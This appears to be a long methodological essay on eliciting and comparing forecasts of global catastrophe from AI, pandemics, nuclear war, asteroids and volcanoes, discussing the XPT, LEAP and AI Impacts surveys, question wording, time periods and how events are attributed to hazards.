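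Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural extinction risk, but they agree only on the order. Ord's 10% for AI is a hundred times his 0.1% for nuclear war, while the superforecasters put AI risk at about five times nuclear risk. They disagree even more about engineered pandemics, which Ord ranks second at about 3%. The superforecasters put extinction from that cause at 0.01%, well below nuclear weapons. Ord defines the event more broadly, which explains some of this 330-fold difference but probably not all of it.

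The superforecasters took AI risk seriously even though they gave it low probabilities. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every answer except the superforecasters' final one on the $50 billion, where nuclear risk came first.

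### Who stayed and who changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had a financial reason to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is good evidence for their explanation, but the extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should give ordinary answers about 2024.

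Participants who commented on the announcement gave simpler explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls.

The expert medians also depend on who signed up and who stayed. According to the comments, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. According to one comment quoting the full report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard extinction by AI as a leading concern. Ord helped to found the movement, so the experts' figures and his are not independent. The experts' ties to it don't show that they are wrong, since people who take a danger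 seriously are more likely to study it.

The well-known 3% estimate for extinction by AI is based on the answers of 29 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives it a 95% interval of 0.49% to 10%. That interval comes from resampling the answers, so it reflects chance in which experts took part but not any skew in the pool. Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI, so a high figure is not just the result of specialists exaggerating their own subject.

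Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted others' answers, are one way to choose between the groups. Participants with higher scores gave lower risks, and the drop was largest among the experts. Their median for an AI catastrophe fell from 12% to 3% in the top-scoring fifth, but that fifth contained only five experts. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

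### LEAP

The XPT closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody has updated its forecasts since. LEAP, from the same institute, avoids that problem by surveying a standing panel every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the round described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. These experts are therefore a broader group than the XPT's AI experts.

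The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios, using Wave 9 of the survey (19 May to 10 June 2026). In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
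|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row gives the panel's probability of an AI catastrophe if that scenario happens. The overall probability also depends on how likely each scenario is, including those in between. If the risk in those intermediate scenarios falls between the two rows, the overall probability for 2100 is between 2% and 10%.

LEAP's organisers had earlier asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched events best, and the average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, but changed the wording after readers objected, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The objection was sound, because an expert could feel sure that progress would be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

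The XPT's follow-up survey found a similar dependence on AI progress. When the institute told superforecasters to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Any estimate of AI risk therefore depends in good part on a forecast of how fast AI will improve. People can check that forecast long before they can check one about extinction.

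LEAP also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid world, the experts' median estimate was 15%, and the median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI. In the slow world, AI's share was about 30%. A rough calculation from these medians leaves about 5% for all other causes in both worlds, which suggests that experts see AI as adding to a fixed risk from other causes. Some panellists objected to separating AI from other causes, arguing that it will play a part in nearly every route to catastrophe. LEAP didn't break the other causes down into pandemics, eruptions and so on, so its results compare AI only with all of them combined.

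Superforecasters were sometimes less sceptical than experts. In LEAP, they gave a median probability of 70% that AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The XPT's superforecasters doubted that AI would cause disasters on an unprecedented scale, which is much harder to test.

### The AI Impacts surveys

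AI Impacts tries to reach everyone who publishes research at leading AI venues. In 2023, it found email addresses for 20,066 recent authors at five conferences and one journal. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people, or 15%, responded. The 2022 survey covered two conferences and drew 738 responses, or 17%. In a pilot, an offer of $50 drew substantially more replies, so the team extended it to everyone.

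Grace and colleagues randomly divided respondents among three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, they got these answers:

| What causes the outcome | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% |

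These medians can't all be right. Extinction caused by losing control of an advanced AI system is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Mentioning a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline also narrows the event, but it didn't change the median.

Grace and colleagues don't present their respondents as reliable forecasters. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the gap of almost 70 years is hard to justify.

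The organisers did more than most to check whether worried people were more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, reports that the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI. This is strong evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the result, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of bias. For example, women were about a third less likely to respond than the average researcher and generally expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, though they made up only about a tenth of those invited.

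A self-selected audience can give very different answers from AI researchers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the first AI Impacts question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers, and the median was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5%. The wording and answer format differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but self-selection probably explains much of such a large gap.

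A more basic problem with comparing the AI Impacts survey results to estimates for other hazards is that the surveys' outcome includes permanent disempowerment, which needn't involve any deaths. Grace concedes that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind. The surveys also leave out asteroids, eruptions and natural pandemics, so anyone comparing the 5% with figures for those hazards has to use figures from different people answering different questions. A fourth wave took place in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described its results as "coming soon".

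### How the surveys compare with volcano and earthquake panels

The panels for Montserrat and the Kolumbo volcano used the Classical Model, and the panels on earthquakes at nuclear sites followed the SSHAC guidelines. The AI surveys match or do better than these panels on several points.

| | Volcano and earthquake panels | XPT | LEAP | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed questions | Volcano panels: yes, and scores set the weights. SSHAC: none | None that set weights, though some questions resolve early | None that set weights, though some questions resolve early | None |
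| Uncertainty ranges | Montserrat: a central estimate and a 90% range | One probability per date | One probability per date and scenario; quartiles for some quantities | One probability for extinction; three points on a curve for dates |
| Panel selection | Specialists in the hazard; SSHAC also has separate assessors and reviewers | Volunteers, classified by publications and work history | Standing panel from four professions, plus superforecasters and the public | All authors at six venues whose addresses the team could find |
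| Causal model | Montserrat: an event tree. SSHAC: competing scientific models | None, but teams wrote down their arguments | Two scenarios for AI progress | None |
| Documentation | Volcano panels: a score for each expert. SSHAC: written reasons | Full report with the teams' arguments | Questions and a summary of reasons | Questions, anonymised data and a plan registered in advance |
| Repetition | Montserrat: repeatedly over a decade | Once | Monthly, mostly with new questions | 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions |

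The survey answers are still useful without ranges because a probability of catastrophe already expresses uncertainty. A volcanologist who estimates a quantity, such as the cost of an evacuation, needs to give a range because a single number doesn't show how confident they are. A range around a probability would show how easily new evidence could shift the expert's view, which is worth knowing but not essential.

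The lack of seed questions is more serious. AI experts gave an estimate of 12% and superforecasters gave 2.13%, but the XPT's organisers have no scores like Montserrat's to show whose judgment deserves more weight. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, though mostly on different kinds of questions, and the AI experts have no comparable record.

A causal model would help people locate their disagreements, and the XPT teams' arguments could be used to build one. The teams debated whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether people would give it control of critical systems, and how it could kill so many people. Some sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. This is a reason to think extinction is less likely, but it hardly affects the chance that a tenth of humanity dies. An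 event tree would show that the argument lowers only the probability of the extinction branch, which readers can't tell from a single overall probability.

The researcher Joseph Carlsmith has set out an example of such a chain for AI. According to Hadshar, he gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people can affordably build AI systems capable of planning and acting strategically, and 80% that they have strong incentives to do so. He gave 40% that building safe versions is much harder than building attractive but unsafe ones, and 65% that some of the unsafe systems then seek power in ways that do more than about a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the probability of all four, 13.5%. A critic who would replace the 40% with 10% but accepts the other figures can easily work out a new result of about 3%. Carlsmith's figures,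 like Ord's, are one person's untested beliefs.

### Attempts to close the gap

Some researchers have started to combine structured elicitation with causal models of AI risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed their approach on cyberattacks that use language models. They break yearly damage into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the cost of each success. If 20 groups each try five times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If a new AI model doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected damage would quadruple.

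The experts give their estimates using the **IDEA protocol** (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). They first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them, and the organisers combine the revised answers. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Having to think about both extremes counters people's tendency to be overconfident. To link the estimates to evidence, the organisers also ask how likely a step would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest one the AI model could solve.

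This procedure supplies two of the missing pieces, ranges and a causal model. It makes only limited use of seed questions. Experts do simple calibration exercises and superforecasters question their reasoning, but the final simulation draws on every expert equally often, so better-calibrated experts don't count for more. The procedure is also slow, and a single model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

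As a check, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This shows that a competent reviewer can catch a planted error in a familiar field, but the test involved only one person and is not evidence that the other nine probabilities were correct.

The method is least suited to events as extreme as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. It covers about the next twelve months, and its scenarios lean towards attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues warn that the ranges cover uncertainty about the average outcome, not the full spread of outcomes, so the method probably underestimates risk where a few enormous events cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling such events separately.

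Other researchers have replaced the human panel with language models to save time and money. A human study using the Delphi method, on which the IDEA protocol is based, typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave one language model several expert personas, such as different kinds of security specialist. The simulated experts make estimates with written reasons, another instance of the model summarises their disagreements anonymously, and they revise. Researchers can easily repeat the exercise with different evidence or a clearer question. When the simulated panels disagreed with human experts about a ransomware attack, Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap to an ambiguous question and got consistent estimates after rewording it.

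They also tested the panels on questions with known answers, asking them to predict how often a particular AI agent succeeds at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. With the two leading models tested, the average error was only about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz caution against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals.

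Even where the simulated panel's point estimates were good, that accuracy may not carry over to catastrophes. In most of the tests, the panel had to estimate missing results from others it was given. On one benchmark, its errors were largest when the hidden agent was better than every agent it had been shown. In replications of expert studies, including one on melting ice sheets, the simulated and human panels differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the humans were also least certain. Estimating the risk of an unprecedented AI disaster combines both difficulties, because it requires a long-range projection beyond anything the panel has seen.

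Using language models to judge the dangers of AI also raises a circularity problem, because the models are the same kind of system as the ones being judged. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) mention this in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop with 22 experts. They call calibrating simulated experts against ground truth a key unresolved challenge, and add that human panels are an uncertain standard because groups of human experts disagree with one another.

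Actuaries can check a flood model against records of past floods, but AI risk models in general are hard to check because they describe catastrophes that have never happened and that the models are meant to help prevent. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because the number of pairs of uncertain quantities that might be linked grows quickly, from ten pairs with five quantities to 45 with ten. Most modellers therefore assume that the quantities are independent. Jackson and colleagues doubt this assumption, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Models that cover only a few scenarios also tend to give a minimum for the total risk, so their results are hard to compare with an asteroid figure that covers every impact.

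The workshop's participants suggested checking parts of a model when nobody can check the whole. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones affect the result most, then concentrate on testing those. In a model of an AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, researchers could measure experimentally how much a language model helps novices with a harmless laboratory procedure. They would still need experts to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how far the disease would spread.

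## Writing questions that mean the same for every hazard

Whichever panel or model supplies the numbers, no later scoring or averaging can fix a comparison between answers to different questions. Before asking for any answers, the organisers have to settle which outcome they mean, over which years and in what sort of world. They also have to decide which hazard an event counts under when it involves two, and in what form people give their answers. When the XPT's organisers changed the answer format and one other thing in a survey of the public, the median answer fell by a factor of 750,000.

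### Events, deaths, extinction and loss of control

Volcanologists estimate how often eruptions of a given size happen, while the XPT's organisers asked about deaths. A super-eruption is the simplest case for turning an estimate of eruption frequency into an estimate of deaths.

1. With a return period of 17,000 years, the chance of at least one super-eruption in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is 1 − (1 − 1/17,000)⁷⁸, or about 0.46%.
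2. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median of 0.05% for a catastrophe over the same years from all natural causes other than pathogens.
3. If super-eruptions accounted for the whole of that 0.05%, the share of them that kill a tenth of humanity would be 0.05 ÷ 0.46, or about 11%.

The 11% is an upper limit, because asteroids and smaller eruptions must account for some of the 0.05%. The limit is also uncertain. It would be 3% if the return period were 5,200 years and 31% if it were 48,000 years, the two ends of the 95% interval.

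Nobody knows whether the superforecasters reasoned this way. One who thought super-eruptions happen once every 100,000 years on average, which fits the older estimates, could have reached 0.05% by assuming that about two in three kill a tenth of humanity. Another who thought they were fairly common but usually survivable could have given the same answer. Asking about frequency and lethality separately would show which view each forecaster held, and volcanologists could then check the frequency estimates.

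A question about deaths also shouldn't specify the size of the eruption. Eruptions of magnitude 7 or more happen about once every 1,200 years, so the chance of one by 2100 is about 6%. If only one in 200 of them killed a tenth of humanity, the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 would still be 0.03%, more than half of the superforecasters' total.

The death toll that counts as a catastrophe matters just as much. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as privacy. The superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2.13% chance, but their definition required the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people. Covid-19, which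 killed several million, would count as a catastrophe under the first definition but not the second.

The XPT left a wide gap between its thresholds for catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe that just qualifies leaves more than seven billion people alive, while extinction leaves fewer than 5,000, a loss of about 99.99994%. In a comment on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Vasco Grilo guessed that many forecasters who gave a probability of extinction had in mind a loss of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. He suggested asking about several thresholds between the two. This would help most with asteroids and eruptions, which could plausibly kill half of humanity but would be unlikely to kill the last remote communities.

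Ordinary deaths can count towards the 10% threshold. Around 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so between 3% and 4% of the people alive today will be dead in five years without any disaster. Read literally, "more than 10% of the people alive at the start die" would include a disaster that killed only 6% or 7%. A question that names a cause and counts only the deaths from it avoids this problem, but a question about deaths "from any cause" needs to exclude ordinary ones explicitly.

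A lasting loss of human control can't serve as a common measure for the four hazards, because asteroids and eruptions can't cause it in the sense that people fear from AI. It may also involve no deaths, so the AI Impacts question that combined it with extinction can't go in a table of death tolls. Organisers can ask about it separately, for AI alone, if they describe an outcome that a later observer could recognise.

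The Forecasting Research Institute tried a compromise in a follow-up to the XPT. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described it in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute defined a group of bad outcomes that covered extinction by AI and cases in which AI at least halved the population and greatly lowered human wellbeing. A census could confirm the halving, but the definition leaves out a bloodless takeover.

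### The period

Published estimates cover anything from one year to a thousand. If the chance of an event is the same every year, converting between periods is easy. Call the yearly chance p and the chance over n years P. Getting through all n years without the event has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, which must equal 1 − P, so

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

The XPT's AI experts put an AI catastrophe at 12% over 78 years, which gives 1 − 0.88^(1/78), or about 0.16% a year.

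A flat rate like this suits asteroids and eruptions but can be badly misleading for AI. Suppose one expert thinks the danger is equal in every year, and another thinks it all falls in the 2030s, when a critical technical advance arrives. Both answer 12% by 2100, and the formula gives 0.16% a year for both. But the first expert puts the chance of catastrophe in the 2030s at 1.6%, and the second puts it at 12%. The converted figure hides this disagreement, which matters to anyone deciding what to spend in the next ten years.

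LEAP's medians for rapid AI progress, 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, don't fit a constant yearly risk. For someone who held all three views, the yearly chance from 2030 to 2050 would be 1 − (0.95 ÷ 0.99)^(1/20), or about 0.21%. Dividing by 0.99 removes the risk before 2030. From 2050 to 2100, the yearly chance would be 1 − (0.90 ÷ 0.95)^(1/50), or about 0.11%. These figures are rough because the medians may come from different people.

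The follow-up that Karger described shows that a question with a single deadline can hide how closely people agree about the longer term. In it, 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. When the question covered the next thousand years and the broader group of outcomes, the figures were 40% and 30%.

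The sceptics and the worried group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Much of their dispute seems to have been about how long the harm would take to follow. But when the organisers lengthened the period, they also widened the definition of the outcome, which may explain some of the convergence.

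Asking about several dates avoids the conversion but can produce inconsistent answers. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, asked scientists at volcano observatories how likely a major eruption was at their own volcano within 3, 30 and 300 years. About ten of the 74 who gave numerical chances put the probability higher for 3 years than for 30, which is impossible because the 30 years include the first three. These scientists may have taken the 30-year question to exclude the eruption they already expected. If so, the wording "at any time from now until 2056" would have prevented the misunderstanding.

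Many of the scientists also seem to have worked out one answer and multiplied it to get the others. Fourteen of them gave a 30-year answer exactly ten times their 3-year answer, and another ten gave one twice as large. Multiplying by ten is about right for a rare event that happens at a constant rate. If respondents did the same for AI, their answers would assume a constant rate, which asking about several dates was meant to avoid. Organisers could give half the respondents the latest date first, to see whether the order changes the answers.

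### What sort of world the answer assumes

An asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on how good AI is in 2030, but the risk from AI does. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Neither figure belongs beside an asteroid estimate until someone has combined them using a stated weight for each scenario:

P = (weight of slow × risk if slow) + (weight of moderate × risk if moderate) + (weight of rapid × risk if rapid).

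Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the closest figures to weights that LEAP had published by then. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario in 2030 and 23% to choose the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Assuming a 5% risk in the moderate scenario, the overall risk is 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 5% + 0.23 × 10%, or about 5.3%. Someone who gives the rapid scenario 60% and the slow one 10% gets 7.7%, and someone who reverses those two weights gets 3.7%.

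These weights are a stopgap, because they are predicted shares of the panel and not probabilities. The 23% also includes worlds where AI has gone well beyond the rapid scenario, because a world counts towards that scenario if it is the closest match. The risk in those worlds could be higher than the 10% that experts gave for the scenario as written. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a later round, in which the panel forecast when the rapid scenario will arrive. These forecasts make better weights, because an expert's chance of arrival by 2030 is a probability.

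A list of plausible scenarios can't replace a probability for each one, because a scenario with a 5% chance and one with a 60% chance can both be plausible. The answers above show how much that difference matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four classes of scenario for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, and calls all four plausible, including the lowest, in which AI progress stalls. Someone also has to match the descriptions in two sets of scenarios before combining probabilities from one with risks from the other.

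Each expert should multiply the probability of each scenario by the risk in that scenario and add the results before anyone averages the panel. Suppose one expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 80% and the risk in that case at 20%, while another puts them at 20% and 2%. If both see no risk otherwise, their totals are 16% and 0.4%, which average 8.2%. Averaging the chances and the risks first gives 50% × 11%, or 5.5%. This figure is lower because averaging first discards the fact that the expert who thinks rapid progress more likely also thinks it more dangerous.

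Estimates also depend on assumptions about precautions, which often go unnoticed. The experts in the MIT study assumed that organisations would keep their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. An asteroid estimate made on the same terms would assume that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. If the aim is to compare what is likely to happen, experts should allow for the precautions they expect people to take against each hazard.

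### Which hazard an event belongs to

Suppose a cult releases a virus that an AI system designed, and it kills a billion people. A survey of pandemic risk would include this event, and a survey of AI risk might too. If both did, anyone who added the two results would count the same deaths twice.

The overlap between AI risk and pandemic risk may be large. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters considered how language models might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the chance of one with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI passed certain milestones. Of that 1.5%, 1.2 points depend on AI. Listing 1.5% under pandemics and 1.2% under AI would count those points twice and give a total of 2.7%, nearly double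 the estimate. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is thousands of times smaller than a catastrophe, so these numbers illustrate the problem but don't measure it for larger events. The study also found that screening orders for synthetic DNA and adding safeguards to AI could bring the risk almost back to 0.3%.

The choice of rule can even reverse a ranking. Take these invented probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100:

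- people release a pathogen made without AI: 0.4%
- people release a pathogen that an AI system designed: 0.6%
- an AI system releases a pathogen without any person deciding on it: 0.3%
- an AI system kills in some other way without any person deciding on it: 0.5%

| Rule for assigning an event | Pandemics | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what kills people | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| By whether a person or an AI system took the decisive step | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
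| By whether it would have happened without AI | 0.4% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Every hazard gets every event it had a part in | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.7% |

Pandemics rank well above AI under the first rule and far below it under the third, even though the forecasters' beliefs are the same in both cases. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI". That wording seems closest to the second rule, but a respondent could reasonably take "directly" to cover the designed virus as well.

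War is even harder to separate from AI, because each can affect the risk of the other. An AI system might report an attack that isn't happening and lead a general to launch missiles. Karger also reports that the worried group would have changed its estimate of AI risk a great deal on learning that major powers had gone to war, perhaps because war would speed up investment in AI. He adds that such an AI race could raise the danger from pathogens. A single catastrophe could therefore involve all three, with a war speeding up AI development and AI then helping to cause a pandemic.

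The decisive-step rule settles most of these cases with little argument. The general's launch counts as nuclear war because a person decided on it, while a launch that an AI system carries out by itself counts as an AI catastrophe. The rule makes AI look less dangerous than many people think it is, because it excludes cases where people use an obedient system to kill. Organisers can correct for that by asking what share of each other hazard's probability would disappear in a world without advanced AI. They can report the result next to the main figures but mustn't add it to them.

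The table needs a row for all other causes, whatever the rule. Otherwise, a comparison of AI, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes would leave out the general's war. The row also lets organisers check whether each person's answers for the separate causes add up to their answer for any cause. The superforecasters' XPT medians for catastrophe add up to about 8%, close to their 9% for any cause. For extinction, the listed causes add up to only about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for any cause. Medians needn't add up to the total, and the pathogen figures came from a separate survey, but a gap that size is worth asking respondents about.

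### Percentages or "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates the XPT's questions about extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI. The 5% fell between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6% for any cause, so the graduates' answers looked ordinary.

In a follow-up, the institute asked members of the same sample again, but first showed them ten events with known probabilities. These included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. **The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.** These medians are 750,000 times lower than 5% and 600,000 times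 lower than 2%, respectively.

The later answers, taken at face value, put the probability of extinction from all causes combined at one fifteenth of Ord's figure for asteroids and comets alone. The earlier answers put that probability at 5%. Trusting either set because it suits one's own view would be a mistake.

The organisers changed both the form of the answer and the examples at once, so we can't separate the effects of the two changes using the published medians. Separating them would take four groups: percentages with and without the examples, and "1 in X" with and without them. The institute has reported only two of those combinations. The same people were also answering for the second time, so some may have reconsidered their answers.

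There is a little evidence on each change alone. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as a percentage than when it is written as "1 in 20 people". Someone who wants to express mild concern might therefore give a lower probability when answering in the "1 in X" form. This fits the direction of the change in answers, but the research is about how people read probabilities, and it gives no reason to expect an effect nearly this large.

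The examples probably had a larger effect. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the least likely examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was as low as could be, in which case the median partly depends on where the list stopped. Ordinary percentages could instead push answers too high, since people who rarely use decimals may treat 1% as the bottom of the scale. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she was an optimist about extinction by AI but put its probability at about 15%.

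Examples can also improve an answer. In the same interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000, though one person's guess proves little.

#### Whether experts are affected too

As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. They should be harder to sway, since many experts had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But even an effect much smaller than the 600,000-fold drop in the public's answers would matter. If a change of format lowered the experts' answers on extinction by AI by a factor of eight, it would erase the difference between them and the superforecasters.

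The tournament's format let participants enter probabilities far below 1%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT data, reports that 13 of 161 predictions were no higher than about 1 in 8 trillion. Some participants, mostly superforecasters, entered exactly zero. Answering in percentages may still have led people to think of numbers near 1%.

Donovan and colleagues' survey of volcanologists is the nearest thing to a test of question wording on professionals. Besides asking for the chance of a major eruption as "1 chance in N", it asked for the number of years within which one was certain, and the number within which one had at least a 50:50 chance. The "1 chance in N" form produced lower probabilities. Thirty-one scientists gave a low chance of an eruption in the next 300 years and then named a much shorter time within which one was certain. Of the 70 respondents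 whose answers the researchers could compare, 71% contradicted themselves at least once, and how confident they felt was mostly unrelated to how consistent they were.

These scientists work at observatories that officially advise governments, and they were answering questions about volcanoes they watch every day. Their contradictory answers don't show which form was more accurate, and some of them may just have been reluctant to write "1 chance in 1". Still, the wording clearly affected their answers even though they knew the subject well.

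#### Work on small probabilities

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute set out plans to study the problem. Morris describes two tests for skilled forecasters, which check whether their judgments of very unlikely events contradict one another and whether those judgments are accurate in simulated worlds where the organisers know the truth. The institute also wanted to try asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. When Karger was interviewed a year later, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on such methods. The first few hundred people had given more accurate forecasts with some methods than with others, but Karger didn't yet know whether the difference would last.

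In the meantime, organisers can use a scale that gives small probabilities as much room as large ones. *The Improbability Scale* proposes replacing a probability p with −log₁₀(p), so that an event scoring one point higher is ten times less likely. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, being struck by lightning in a given year 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot 8.1. The public's two medians for extinction would score 1.3 and 7.2. Stan Pinsent, another commenter on Morris's post, suggested a similar but simpler method in which respondents first choose a tenfold range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

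### A template for the four hazards

The wording below keeps everything the same except the cause:

> What is the probability that, within some span of five years or less between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2100, **[cause]** kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that span? Include deaths from any famine, disease or war it sets off. Leave out people who would have died anyway. Allow for the precautions you expect people to take.

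Respondents also answer for periods ending in 2030 and 2050. Every period starts on the same day in 2027. For each hazard, they also give the chance of extinction, defined as the population falling below 5,000. Respondents are asked to correct their answers if they give a higher probability for 2050 than for 2100, or for extinction than for catastrophe.

All respondents use the same answer form for every hazard, choosing a power of ten and then a number, which the form displays both as a percentage and as chances in 10 million. The fixed denominator avoids comparisons between figures such as "1 in 300" and "1 in 40,000", which *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against. Runs of heads from a fair coin can serve as examples, because they cover the scale evenly and have nothing to do with disasters. The chance of three heads in a row is 1 in 8, of ten about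 1 in 1,000, and of twenty about 1 in a million. Some respondents, chosen at random, should see a list that stops at ten heads, so that the organisers can measure how much the examples influence the answers.

| Hazard | Wording for [cause] | Borderline cases | Steps to ask about separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | "the impact of an asteroid or comet of any size" | A war that starts because a government mistakes the impact for an attack counts here | Chance that an object over 1 km hits; share of such impacts that kill a tenth of humanity |
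| Volcanoes | "a volcanic eruption of any magnitude" | Famine after failed harvests counts here | Chance of an eruption of magnitude 8 or more; share of such eruptions that kill a tenth; chance that a smaller one does |
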